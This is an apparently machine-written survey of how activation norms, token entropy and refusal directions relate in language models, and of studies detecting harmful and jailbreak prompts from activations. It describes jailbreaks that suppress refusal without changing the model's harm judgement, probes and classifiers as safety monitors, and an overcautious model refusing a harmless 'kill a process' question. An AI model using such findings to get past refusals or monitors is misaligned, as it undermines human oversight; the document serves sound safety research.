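# Activation signatures of harmful prompts and refusals in language models, and controlling for token entropy

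## Activations, refusals and token entropy: the basic concepts

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Each layer of the network revises these vectors. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Researchers look for traces of that training in the activation vectors. They study whether the vectors differ between harmful and harmless requests, whether they differ in length or direction, and whether the difference is related to the refusal that follows.

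Suppose a researcher runs 200 harmful requests and 200 ordinary ones through a chat model and finds that the activation vectors are, on average, a tenth longer for the harmful requests. The network may have detected harm, or the harmful requests may contain rarer words in less usual combinations. If vector length merely tracks how predictable a text is, medieval verse or a garbled invoice would produce the same gap. A safety monitor that measured length would be useful in the first case, but in the second it would flag every unusual document. The gap alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and some ways of measuring length produce a gap where there is no real difference.

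### From tokens to predictions

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word. In practice, these probabilities are over tokens, and most current models compute them with an architecture called the transformer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe this architecture for Meta's Llama models, whose design strongly influenced other open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

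An embedding table first turns each token into a vector, typically with thousands of coordinates. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron), and each block adds its output to the vector it received:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector at one token position as it enters block $i$, and $F_i$ is the computation inside the block. The running vector $h$ is called the residual stream. In its university course notes, the Bau Lab credits this idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic (2021). At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus the sum of all block outputs so far, so whatever one block adds stays there until a later block adds its negative.

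The feed-forward block processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. For each token, it adds a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it. A mask blocks later tokens, so the vector at the third word of a request cannot reflect a tenth word that makes the request harmful.

RMSNorm, the normalisation step in the equation, rescales a vector of $d$ coordinates to a fixed length:

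$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

(Older models use a similar operation, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates.) Doubling every number in the residual stream leaves the next block's input unchanged, so each block receives the stream's direction without its length. Length still has an indirect effect, because a block's output turns a long vector less than a short one. An update of length 10 at right angles to the stream turns a stream of length 20 by about 27 degrees and a stream of length 100 by about 6 degrees.

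After the last block, the model normalises once more, multiplies the result by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. Some models contain "entropy neurons", which act through this last normalisation to make the prediction more or less confident. These neurons are one reason to expect a link between vector length and predictability.

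### Two places to read a prompt

Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* points out that a chat model also just continues a sequence of tokens. A chat template turns a conversation into such a sequence, inserting control tokens that mark where each speaker's message begins or ends. In many models, the template finishes with tokens that open the assistant's turn. Without these, the model may continue the user's message. Even models derived from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, can use different control tokens.

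Studies of harmful prompts mostly measure activations at either the last token of the user's instruction or the last token before the reply. The second comes at the end of the chat template, after the user's text. Attention gives both positions access to the whole request, but measuring at each has different weaknesses.

Prompts can end in different tokens, such as a question mark or a noun, so comparing activations at the instruction's last token mixes the effect of the request with the effect of that token. The last token before the reply is the same template marker in every prompt, which removes that problem. But the model also predicts the first token of its answer from this position, so an approaching refusal is likely to show up in the activation vector. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the instruction's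 last token that is distinct from the refusal direction, which raises refusal when added and lowers it when removed. Two studies that both report "the activation on harmful prompts" may therefore have measured different things if they used different token positions.

### Length, direction and why raw sizes mislead

The length of an activation vector is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. To compare the directions of two vectors $a$ and $b$, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them:

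$$\|a\| = \sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Multiplying a vector by three triples its norm but doesn't change its cosine with any other vector. A model's activations for harmful prompts could therefore, in principle, differ from those for other prompts in norm alone, in direction alone, or in both.

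Norms depend heavily on where in the network one measures. When a block adds an update $u$ to the stream $h$, the new squared length is

$$\|h+u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\,h \cdot u + \|u\|^2$$

and this exceeds the old one unless $u$ points against $h$ strongly enough for the middle term to outweigh the last. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes the result as a geometric bias toward growth: addition alone tends to lengthen the stream. The amount varies by model. Across the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. In GPT-2 small that came to about 11% per layer, so the hypothetical researcher's gap of a tenth is roughly what one extra layer of depth adds in that model.

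Within a single layer, a few coordinates of the hidden state can be far larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these massive activations and loosely defined them as coordinates whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. If all 4,096 coordinates of that model's hidden state were at the median, its norm would be about 13, but a single massive coordinate raises it above 2,600. LLaMA2-7B's massive activations appear in the same two coordinates for any input, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Some other models have them only at the first token, while others also have them at commas and at words such as "and" and "of".

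The size of massive activations depends very little on what a prompt means. When the 2024 team set those in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. When they set them to their average values instead, accuracy did not change. The model therefore needs these activations as constants. The 2026 study by Sun and colleagues found that one or two early blocks write them, the residual stream carries them, and late blocks cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, they enter at the 4th of 64 blocks and leave at the 62nd, so nearly every middle layer a researcher might choose contains them.

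The effect is strongest at the first token, where *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports activations hundreds or even thousands of times larger than at other tokens. This makes averages over a whole prompt misleading. If the first token has a norm of 2,600 and every other token has a norm of 13, a ten-token prompt averages about 272 and a forty-token prompt about 78. The shorter prompt's average is three and a half times as high, although the ordinary tokens have the same norm in both. If the harmful requests in a dataset happen to be shorter than the harmless ones, or to contain a full stop where the others have none, an average over all positions will show a gap between the two groups.

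Activation sizes are even harder to compare between models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, through 27 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from eight open families and recorded the largest single coordinate in each. In the 24 checkpoints of the main analysis, the peaks ranged over nearly four orders of magnitude, from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it. Parameter count explains little of this range, since even at 27 billion parameters the Gemma3 peak was more than 370 times that of Qwen3.5. The maximum was in the residual stream in 22 of the 24 checkpoints.

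The survey also compared three Qwen2.5 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The peak stayed level at 1.5 billion parameters and almost level at 7 billion, but at 32 billion it fell from 30,848 to 22,144, and the tuning mainly changed the late layers. A difference in activation size between a base model and its chat version may therefore come from tuning in general and be unrelated to refusals. Chen and colleagues measured single coordinates, not norms, so their ratios do not apply to whole vectors. However, a vector's norm is at least as large as its largest coordinate, so a peak of 696,320 means the norm at that token is at least 696,320.

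A researcher can reduce most of these difficulties by comparing prompts within one model, at one layer and one position, and leaving out the first token, but predictability remains a problem.

### Entropy, surprisal and perplexity

"Predictable" covers two quantities that can point in opposite directions. Surprisal belongs to the token that actually came. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to token $x_t$ after the preceding text $x_{<t}$. Token entropy belongs to the whole forecast before any token comes, and sums over every token $x$ in the vocabulary:

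$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad H_t = -\sum_x p(x \mid x_{<t}) \log p(x \mid x_{<t})$$

*Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024) defines entropy as the expected value of surprisal, or the average surprisal if the model's probabilities were correct. Entropy is high when the probability is spread evenly over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on one. Surprisal and entropy are both measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms.

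Suppose a model has processed "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and three other tokens 0.01 each. The entropy is about 0.17 nats, which is very low. If "Paris" comes next, the surprisal is 0.03 nats. If one of the other three tokens comes next, the model's confident prediction was wrong and the surprisal is 4.6 nats, but the entropy is still 0.17 nats because the predicted probabilities are the same. If, after a different sentence, the model spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, the surprisal is 4.6 nats whichever of them comes next, and the entropy is also 4.6 nats. A researcher who recorded only surprisal could not distinguish the confident wrong prediction from the uncertain one.

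Perplexity condenses a whole text of $T$ tokens into one number, the exponential of its average surprisal:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\right)$$

Jurafsky and Martin call perplexity the standard intrinsic measure of a language model's performance. Here we fix the model and use perplexity to compare texts. Two tokens with surprisals of 0.03 and 4.6 nats give a perplexity of about 10, and so do two tokens that each had a probability of one in ten. Perplexity therefore doesn't distinguish a prompt that is mildly unusual throughout from one that is ordinary except for a single very unexpected word.

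Research on human reading distinguishes surprisal from entropy for a related reason. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) uses surprisal to measure how readers respond to a word and entropy to measure how they anticipate it. It cites earlier work in which entropy predicted reading times on three of four English datasets.

In a transformer, the entropy and surprisal associated with a position also refer to different tokens. The vector at position $t$ produces the prediction for token $t+1$, whose entropy is $H_{t+1}$, whereas the surprisal of token $t$ comes from the vector at position $t-1$. At the last token before the reply, the prompt's perplexity measures how predictable the user's wording was, while the entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply. That entropy may be very low if the model is about to refuse with a stock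 phrase. Adjusting for perplexity may remove a confounder, a factor that influences both the harmful label and the vector length, whereas adjusting for this entropy may remove a mediator, a step in the refusal process itself.

### Harm, jailbreaks, recognition and refusal

The researcher in the opening case labeled one set of prompts "harmful" and the other "ordinary". These labels describe the requests, and people assign them according to some policy before any model processes the prompts. A safety-trained model is meant to refuse the harmful ones. A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request inside additional text meant to stop the model from refusing. That text has its own length, layout and vocabulary, so it may be the reason that vectors differ between jailbreak prompts and plain questions.

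To claim that a model recognises harm internally, one must at least show that its activations separate harmful from harmless requests. The claim is much stronger if altering those activations changes how the model classifies a request. Refusal is a behaviour in which the model's reply declines the request. Recognition and refusal can each occur without the other. A cautious model may refuse a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". Conversely, Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak methods weaken the refusal signal without reversing the model's internal judgement that the request is harmful. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed that judgement. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a training method to tie harmfulness and refusal together, also starts from the finding that the two are separable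 directions.

If the model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, longer activation vectors on the harmful requests could reflect either recognition of harm or refusal. Distinguishing the two therefore requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

### How large is a difference?

Cohen's $d$ is one of the two main measures studies use to report the gap between two sets of prompts. It is an effect size, the difference between the two sets' averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread within the sets. Researchers often call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a statistical primer, warns that these benchmarks are arbitrary.

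AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score does no better than chance. A value near 0 is as informative as one near 1 because the score still separates the sets, but in reverse order. Flipping the score's sign turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, as *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* explains for the same measure in medicine. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. One vector with a massive activation can inflate the standard deviation and distort $d$, but it changes AUROC only through the pairs that include it.

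When both sets follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the researcher's vectors are on average a tenth longer on harmful prompts, and the norms within each set have a standard deviation of a fifth of the average, $d$ is about 0.5 and AUROC about 0.64. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, choosing the one with the longer vector would then identify the harmful prompt about 64% of the time.

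## Why activation size varies with how predictable the text is

A researcher who finds that activation vectors are 10% longer on harmful requests needs to know whether unusual wording alone could lengthen them. At the last layer, a known mechanism links vector length to the entropy of the model's prediction. But this mechanism does not guarantee that longer vectors go with less certain predictions, and it doesn't apply directly to the middle layers, where researchers often measure activations.

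### How length affects the prediction at the last layer

Researchers call the matrix that turns the final vector into logits the output matrix, or unembedding matrix, $W_U$. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of ways to measure a model's uncertainty, write the model's last step as

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h))$$

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only the differences between logits affect the result. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but halving every logit halves the differences and brings the probabilities closer together.

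Because normalisation removes overall length, growth matters only when the vector grows in some directions more than in others. Suppose $h$ consists of a readable part $r$, which the output matrix turns into logits, and an ignored part $n$ at right angles to it, which the matrix maps to almost nothing. The logits are then approximately

$$z \approx \sqrt{d}\,\frac{W_U\,r}{\sqrt{\|r\|^2 + \|n\|^2}}$$

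The ignored part appears only in the denominator, so a larger $n$ shrinks every logit by the same factor. The most likely token stays the same, but its lead shrinks and entropy rises.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0, and the vector has a readable part of length 10 and no ignored part. The probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the entropy is about 0.44 nats. If a component then adds an ignored part of length 17.3, the total length doubles to 20, the logits halve to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The entropy rises to about 0.83 nats, although the most likely token is the same. The last two rows of the table start from that state and lengthen the vector in two other ways.

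| Change | Readable length | Ignored length | Total length | Logits | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.44 |
| Add an ignored part | 10 | 17.3 | 20 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.83 |
| Then double only the readable part | 20 | 17.3 | 26.5 | 3.0, 1.5, 0 | 0.62 |
| Or double both parts | 20 | 34.6 | 40 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.83 |

Each change lengthens the vector, but entropy rises in the first case, falls in the second and stays the same in the third, so greater length alone does not show whether the prediction is more or less certain. The logits scale with the share of the vector's length that lies in readable directions. A new readable component can also change the vector's direction, which changes the logits relative to each other. The prediction sharpens if the component raises the most likely token's logit and flattens if it raises the second most likely token's.

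### Entropy neurons

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that trained models use the ignored directions in this way. A neuron here is one unit inside a feed-forward block. It adds its own fixed vector of output weights to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer with unusually large output weights and almost no direct effect on the logits. Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons after finding that increasing their activation changed the entropy of the prediction more than increasing the activation of other neurons did. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons were probably useful, but nobody had explained how they worked.

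The 2024 team first looked for directions that the output matrix ignores. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix converts 768 coordinates into 50,257 logits. A singular value decomposition ranks the directions of the residual stream by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, and the amplification drops close to zero at around the 755th direction. That leaves about a dozen directions that hardly affect the logits, which the team call an effective null space. For a neuron with output weights $w_i$, they measured the fraction of its length in that space:

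$$\rho_i = \frac{\|V_0^{\top} w_i\|}{\|w_i\|}$$

Here the columns of $V_0$ are the ignored directions. A neuron that writes only into them has a $\rho$ of 1, while a random vector in GPT-2 Small would have about 0.12, since 12 of the 768 directions hold about 1/64 of its squared length. The entropy neurons wrote almost entirely into this null space.

The team then tested whether these neurons work by changing the vector's length. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and recorded how much the model's loss changed, the loss being the next token's surprisal. This gave the neuron's total effect. They repeated the replacement while holding the final LayerNorm's denominator at its original value, so that a change in length could no longer rescale the logits. What remained was the direct effect. The share that passes through normalisation is

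$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

On 25,600 tokens of web text, holding the denominator fixed greatly changed the effect of six entropy neurons, leaving some with only a small fraction of it. Doing the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons made no significant difference.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in all seven models they examined: GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. Training choices may explain part of this difference. The team compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, and the version with dropout had a more pronounced set of ignored directions. A link between activation length and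 entropy found in GPT-2 may therefore be much weaker in another model.

One experiment shows why the link could reverse across texts. The researchers repeated 100-token passages, which made the second copy of each highly predictable. GPT-2 Small's entropy fell sharply on the second copy, but the average activation of one strong entropy neuron rose. When the researchers prevented that rise, entropy fell by up to a further 70%. The neuron acts as a hedge, since it slightly raises the model's loss when a confident prediction is right and prevents a very large loss when the prediction is wrong. Its activity raises entropy at any given position, but it is more active on some texts where entropy is low anyway. In a comparison across texts, activations could therefore have more length in the ignored directions on the more predictable text.

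The same study also found "token frequency neurons," which change entropy by shifting the logits toward or away from each token's overall frequency in the training data. These neurons act on the logits directly, so they can change entropy without using the ignored directions.

### Later tests of the mechanism

If entropy neurons work through normalisation, they should stop working in a model that has none. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed normalisation from four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the denominator in each normalisation step with a constant, one step at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. The entropy neurons, which they call confidence neurons, were inactive in the resulting models, which supports the 2024 account.

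The modified models also predicted text nearly as well as the originals. On a filtered test set, their average loss was 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than the best comparison model's. To keep training stable, Baroni and colleagues had added a penalty that pushed the final vectors at different positions toward the same spread of coordinates, which is nearly the same as pushing them toward the same length. GPT-2 therefore needs little variation in final vector length to predict well. The original models do use length to adjust their confidence, but this improves their predictions only slightly.

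In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found the mechanism in Gemma 2 2B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. At layer 25, about 0.4% of the dictionary's entries aligned substantially with the ten directions that the output matrix amplifies least. Removing some of these entries from the residual stream changed output entropy much more than removing randomly chosen ones, and the change shrank when the researchers held the normalisation scale fixed. The combined activation of one pair of entries correlated strongly with output entropy.

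Other entries in the same ignored directions barely affected entropy. The researchers suggest these may carry a signal for attention sinks, which are positions, usually the first token, that receive attention when there is nothing more useful to retrieve. So a vector can have length in the ignored directions for reasons unrelated to confidence.

Safety training could in principle have changed the entropy neurons, which would complicate comparisons between a base model and its chat version. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights in each model and selected the 10 whose effects on the logits varied least. The selections for base and post-trained models overlapped heavily, and the shared neurons had very similar weights. The study concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain why the two kinds of model differ in confidence. *Context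 Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons help regulate how much a model copies from its prompt when the prompt conflicts with what it learned in training.

### How models represent entropy and surprise

Entropy neurons act at the very end of the network, so studying them doesn't show whether earlier layers also reflect how predictable a text is. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) studied this question in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an 80-layer model. They call surprisal "surprise".

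They looked for traces of several quantities in the activation vector at position $t$. These included the current token's surprisal $s_t$, the entropy $H_t$ of the model's prediction for that token, and the entropies $H_{t+1}$ and $H_{t+2}$ of the model's next two predictions. They also examined the previous token's surprisal, running averages of entropy and surprisal, and the excess surprisal $s_t - H_t$, which is positive when a token was more surprising than the model's uncertainty implied.

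To find a representation of each quantity, the researchers sorted activation vectors by its value, divided them into bins with equal numbers of vectors, and averaged each bin to get a centroid. For every quantity, the centroids formed an ordered curve through activation space, from low values to high. If the vectors contained no trace of surprisal, the centroids for low and high surprisal would differ only by chance. These curves are from layer 21, about a quarter of the way through the network, so predictability affects activations long before the last layer.

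An ordered curve shows only that a quantity is present in the activations. To test whether the model uses it, Asvin G. and Lindsey steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while it ran. Steering toward the high-surprisal centroids raised the entropy of the output, and steering toward the low-surprisal centroids lowered it. The size of the change roughly matched the range of the bins.

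Steering toward the centroids for entropy itself barely changed output entropy. Across bins from 0 to 0.93 nats, output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chat contexts and 0.06 nats on web text. The researchers steered layers 0 to 39 for surprisal but only layers 4 to 20 for entropy, which could explain some of the difference in results, although they steered more strongly in the entropy test.

A simpler experiment without steering points the same way. The researchers fixed a context, appended one token chosen from different ranks of the model's prediction, and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The results fitted a straight line fairly well:

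$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{s - H}{H} + \beta$$

If the model's entropy was 1 nat and the appended token had a surprisal of 3 nats, the fraction on the right is 2, and the equation predicts higher entropy than an unsurprising token would produce. The slope $a$ was similar for the base model on web text and the chat model on both web text and chat format. The intercept $\beta$ was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chat format, where entropy dropped even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

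In a study of harmful prompts, odd wording can therefore change later activations as well as the prompt's perplexity. An unexpected word affects the vector at its own position and tends to make the next prediction less certain. The researchers did not identify how the first effect leads to the second, so entropy neurons may or may not be involved.

Entropy also depends on the text's format and origin. The chat version of Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text without a chat template. It also had lower entropy on its own answers than on other models' answers to the same questions, even when the researchers placed those answers in the user's turn. If a researcher used model-written harmless prompts and human-written harmful ones, the two sets could differ in entropy just because of their origin.

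The representations depended on where the text came from. For most quantities, the chat model's centroids on web text pointed in similar directions to the base model's, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.74. On the chat model's own replies, the cosines with the base model's centroids were slightly negative. A surprisal direction estimated from web text may therefore fail to capture surprisal in a model's replies.

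### Why the argument changes at middle layers

The centroid experiments concern where vectors lie in activation space, so they don't show whether surprising tokens have longer vectors. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated another geometric measure, the number of independent directions needed to describe the set of token vectors in a prompt. Across 2,244 prompts and several models, this number was higher for prompts with higher average surprisal, starting from the early layers. This result doesn't settle the question of length either, because vectors can spread over more directions without becoming longer.

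The final-normalisation argument can't settle how activation size relates to predictability in a middle layer, because the output matrix isn't applied directly to that layer's vector. Many blocks process the vector first, and they may use directions that the output matrix does not use. They may also shorten it, as late blocks do when they cancel massive activations.

Applying the output matrix to a middle layer's vector yields a probability distribution, but not the one from which the model chooses its next token. Liang and colleagues include this readout in their survey.

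A more general reason for longer vectors does apply at any layer. Adding a component at right angles to the stream always lengthens it. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds on this fact to argue that vector length indicates how intensively a model is reasoning. Its proof assumes that reasoning adds a component roughly at right angles to the basic meaning of the text. But such a component would lengthen the vector whatever it represented, including harmful content, an unusual spelling or a foreign language.

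### Measured correlations

The same study, by Zhang and colleagues, has the clearest measurements of how the length of the residual stream vector relates to the entropy of the model's final output. It reports Spearman correlations, which compare the rank order of two quantities and range from −1 to 1. Over the last quarter of the layers, the correlation was 0.64 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.63 in Qwen3-8B, 0.67 in Qwen3-14B and 0.52 in LLaMA3-8B, so longer vectors tended to go with less certain predictions in all four models.

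The positive correlation between vector length and entropy is what one would expect if variation in the ignored directions dominated. The researchers instead argue, by analogy with image classifiers, that tokens critical to a correct continuation require sharply separated logits, which in turn require longer vectors. But sharper separation would normally lower entropy, which would make the correlation negative. A language model also normalises its final vector, so greater length cannot separate the logits unless the readable share also grows. Total length alone cannot decide between the two explanations, but splitting the vectors into readable and ignored parts would help.

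They also tested whether long vectors matter to the model's performance. In the last quarter of Qwen3-14B's layers, they scaled unusually long vectors down to a tenth of their size. Accuracy on reasoning benchmarks fell much further than when they shrank the same proportion of vectors chosen at random. Long vectors therefore tend to occur at important positions. The experiment doesn't show that length itself carries the information, because shrinking a vector also makes each later block's update about ten times larger relative to it, which can distort the result.

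These correlations may differ for user prompts, because the study focuses on text that models generated while solving problems. The correlations also cover only the late layers, where vector length rises steeply. In those layers, the entropy computed from each layer's own output correlated negatively with the final entropy, between −0.23 and −0.35, so even a late layer's output can be misleading about the final prediction's uncertainty.

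*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from activations about two-thirds of the way through four models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers used a tool that translates an activation vector into a short written explanation. Because each explanation takes a lot of compute, they wanted an easily computed signal to identify the tokens whose explanations would mention a threat, such as an instruction hidden in a document. They recorded vector length, surprisal, entropy and ten other signals at every token.

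The signals fell into three families, based on the activation vector, the attention pattern and the predicted probabilities. The average absolute rank correlation between signals from different families was only 0.208. That average covers many pairs besides activation norm and entropy, so it isn't directly comparable to the figures above, but it gives little reason to treat the norm as a substitute for entropy at this depth. A few fixed coordinates also accounted for most of the norm at these layers, so the raw norm largely measured those coordinates.

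In Torrielli and colleagues' results on hidden instructions, the relation between vector length and entropy differed between models. Relevant tokens tended to have lower entropy in all four models (AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.45). They also tended to have shorter vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B (AUROCs of 0.36 and 0.35), but longer ones in the two Gemma models (0.60 and 0.62). Across all 14 combinations of model and dataset tested, length and entropy were both higher or both lower for relevant tokens in eight, and differed in opposite directions in six, though a few of the values were close to chance.

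So if activation vectors are 10% longer at this depth for some prompts, a researcher can't tell whether the model's predictions on those prompts were more or less certain without also measuring entropy.

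## Comparisons of activation size on harmful, jailbreak and ordinary prompts

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) directly compared activations on jailbreak and ordinary prompts in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, and the average sizes look much alike. They ran both kinds of prompt through eight open models. Three were base models (GPT-J-6B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), and three were instruction-tuned relatives of these (GPT-JT-6B, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct). The other two were a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct with its refusal behaviour removed and Mamba-2.8b, a state-space model rather than a transformer.

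At each layer, they computed the length of the vector at every token position $t$ and averaged it over the prompts in each class $c$:

$$\bar{M}_c(t) = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{n \in c}\|h_{n,t}\|$$

The researchers showed heatmaps of the logarithms of these averages, by layer and position, for the three instruction-tuned models. The maps for the two classes were broadly similar, especially for LLaMA and Mistral. Subtracting one map from the other left small differences at particular positions, which they describe as consistent across layers. They conclude that jailbreak prompts cause subtle, structured changes and no general disruption.

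The evidence for the small differences is weak. The study reports no effect size or significance test for them, and a map of 32 layers and 500 positions would have 16,000 cells, so some would show differences by chance. Consistency across layers adds little evidence because the residual stream carries activations from one layer to the next, so a chance difference at layer 10 will probably still be there at layer 15.

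Padding could also produce such differences. Researchers fill shorter prompts with meaningless padding tokens so that they can process prompts of different lengths together, and Kadali and Papalexakis averaged over this padded length. They do not report excluding the padding. Suppose that in both classes the activation vector has a norm of 13 at a real token and 20 at a padding token. If 80% of jailbreak prompts but only 10% of ordinary ones still contain text at position 200, the average norm there is 14.4 for jailbreak prompts and 19.3 for ordinary ones. The ordinary prompts appear to have vectors a third larger, although real tokens have the same norm in both classes.

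The study doesn't report matching the prompts on length or perplexity either. Its jailbreaks are mostly persona scripts, role-play and explicit orders to ignore safety rules, so they differ from ordinary questions in wording as well as purpose. Even a reliable difference in activation size could therefore come from the wording.

### A classifier that works without a size difference

Kadali and Papalexakis had more success in detecting jailbreaks with a method that does not depend on vector length. They stacked the vectors from one layer into a three-dimensional block, indexed by prompt, position and coordinate, and approximated it as a sum of 20 simple components:

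$$\mathcal{X} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_r \circ b_r \circ c_r$$

Each component combines a pattern across prompts ($a_r$), one across positions ($b_r$) and one across coordinates ($c_r$). A small classifier took each prompt's 20 values in the $a_r$ patterns as input and achieved high F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on all eight models. Because the components include a value for each coordinate, they can capture a vector's direction even when its length is unremarkable.

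The classifier may still have learned something other than harm. If one component's position pattern is concentrated after position 200, a prompt's value on that component will largely depend on whether the prompt is that long. The classes also became separable in early layers. The researchers take this as a sign that models encode adversarial intent soon after the input, but differences in vocabulary and layout would probably also appear in early layers. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an early-layer probe separated two harmless collections of text (AUROC 0.866) better than it separated harmful from harmless prompts (AUROC 0.643).

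An earlier test of the tensor method, *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025), used the same dataset with smaller samples. With 240 prompts on GPT-J, F1 at layers 4, 5 and 15 ranged from 77% to 90% for attention outputs and from 53% to 76% for whole-layer outputs, depending on the classifier. If half the prompts were jailbreaks, a classifier that labeled every prompt a jailbreak would have an F1 of 67%.

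Kadali and Papalexakis also used their classifier to skip layers in the LLaMA model without refusals, whenever the estimated probability of a jailbreak at a layer exceeded 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts, while 94 of 100 ordinary prompts still got normal answers. They counted a jailbreak as stopped if the reply was truncated, repetitive or incoherent, so the model may have broken down in some of the 78 cases. The result doesn't show what the classifier detects, because a classifier that had learned to recognise long role-play scripts would also trigger the skipping on jailbreaks.

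### Why distance is not length

Some experiments measure the distance between the average harmful vector and the average harmless one, and this is easy to mistake for a difference in size. The two are related by

$$\|a-b\|^2 = (\|a\|-\|b\|)^2 + 2\,\|a\|\,\|b\|\,(1-\cos(a,b))$$

The first term on the right comes from the difference in length and the second from the angle. If two vectors are both 300 long and have a cosine of 0.99, the first term is zero, but the vectors are about 42 apart. Two parallel vectors with lengths of 300 and 342 are also 42 apart, so a small angle between long vectors can produce as much distance as a clear difference in length.

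This ambiguity affects an informal forum experiment on Pythia-1.4B, a base model with 24 layers. The average vectors for harmful and safe prompts were furthest apart at layer 15, at a distance of 41.63, and their cosine stayed above 0.99 until layer 23. The experimenter concluded that the prompts differed in magnitude and hardly at all in direction. But if both averages had a length of about 294 and their cosine was 0.99, the angle alone would account for the whole distance. The experimenter did also report that safe prompts had longer vectors until the final layers, which is the reverse of the hypothetical researcher's result.

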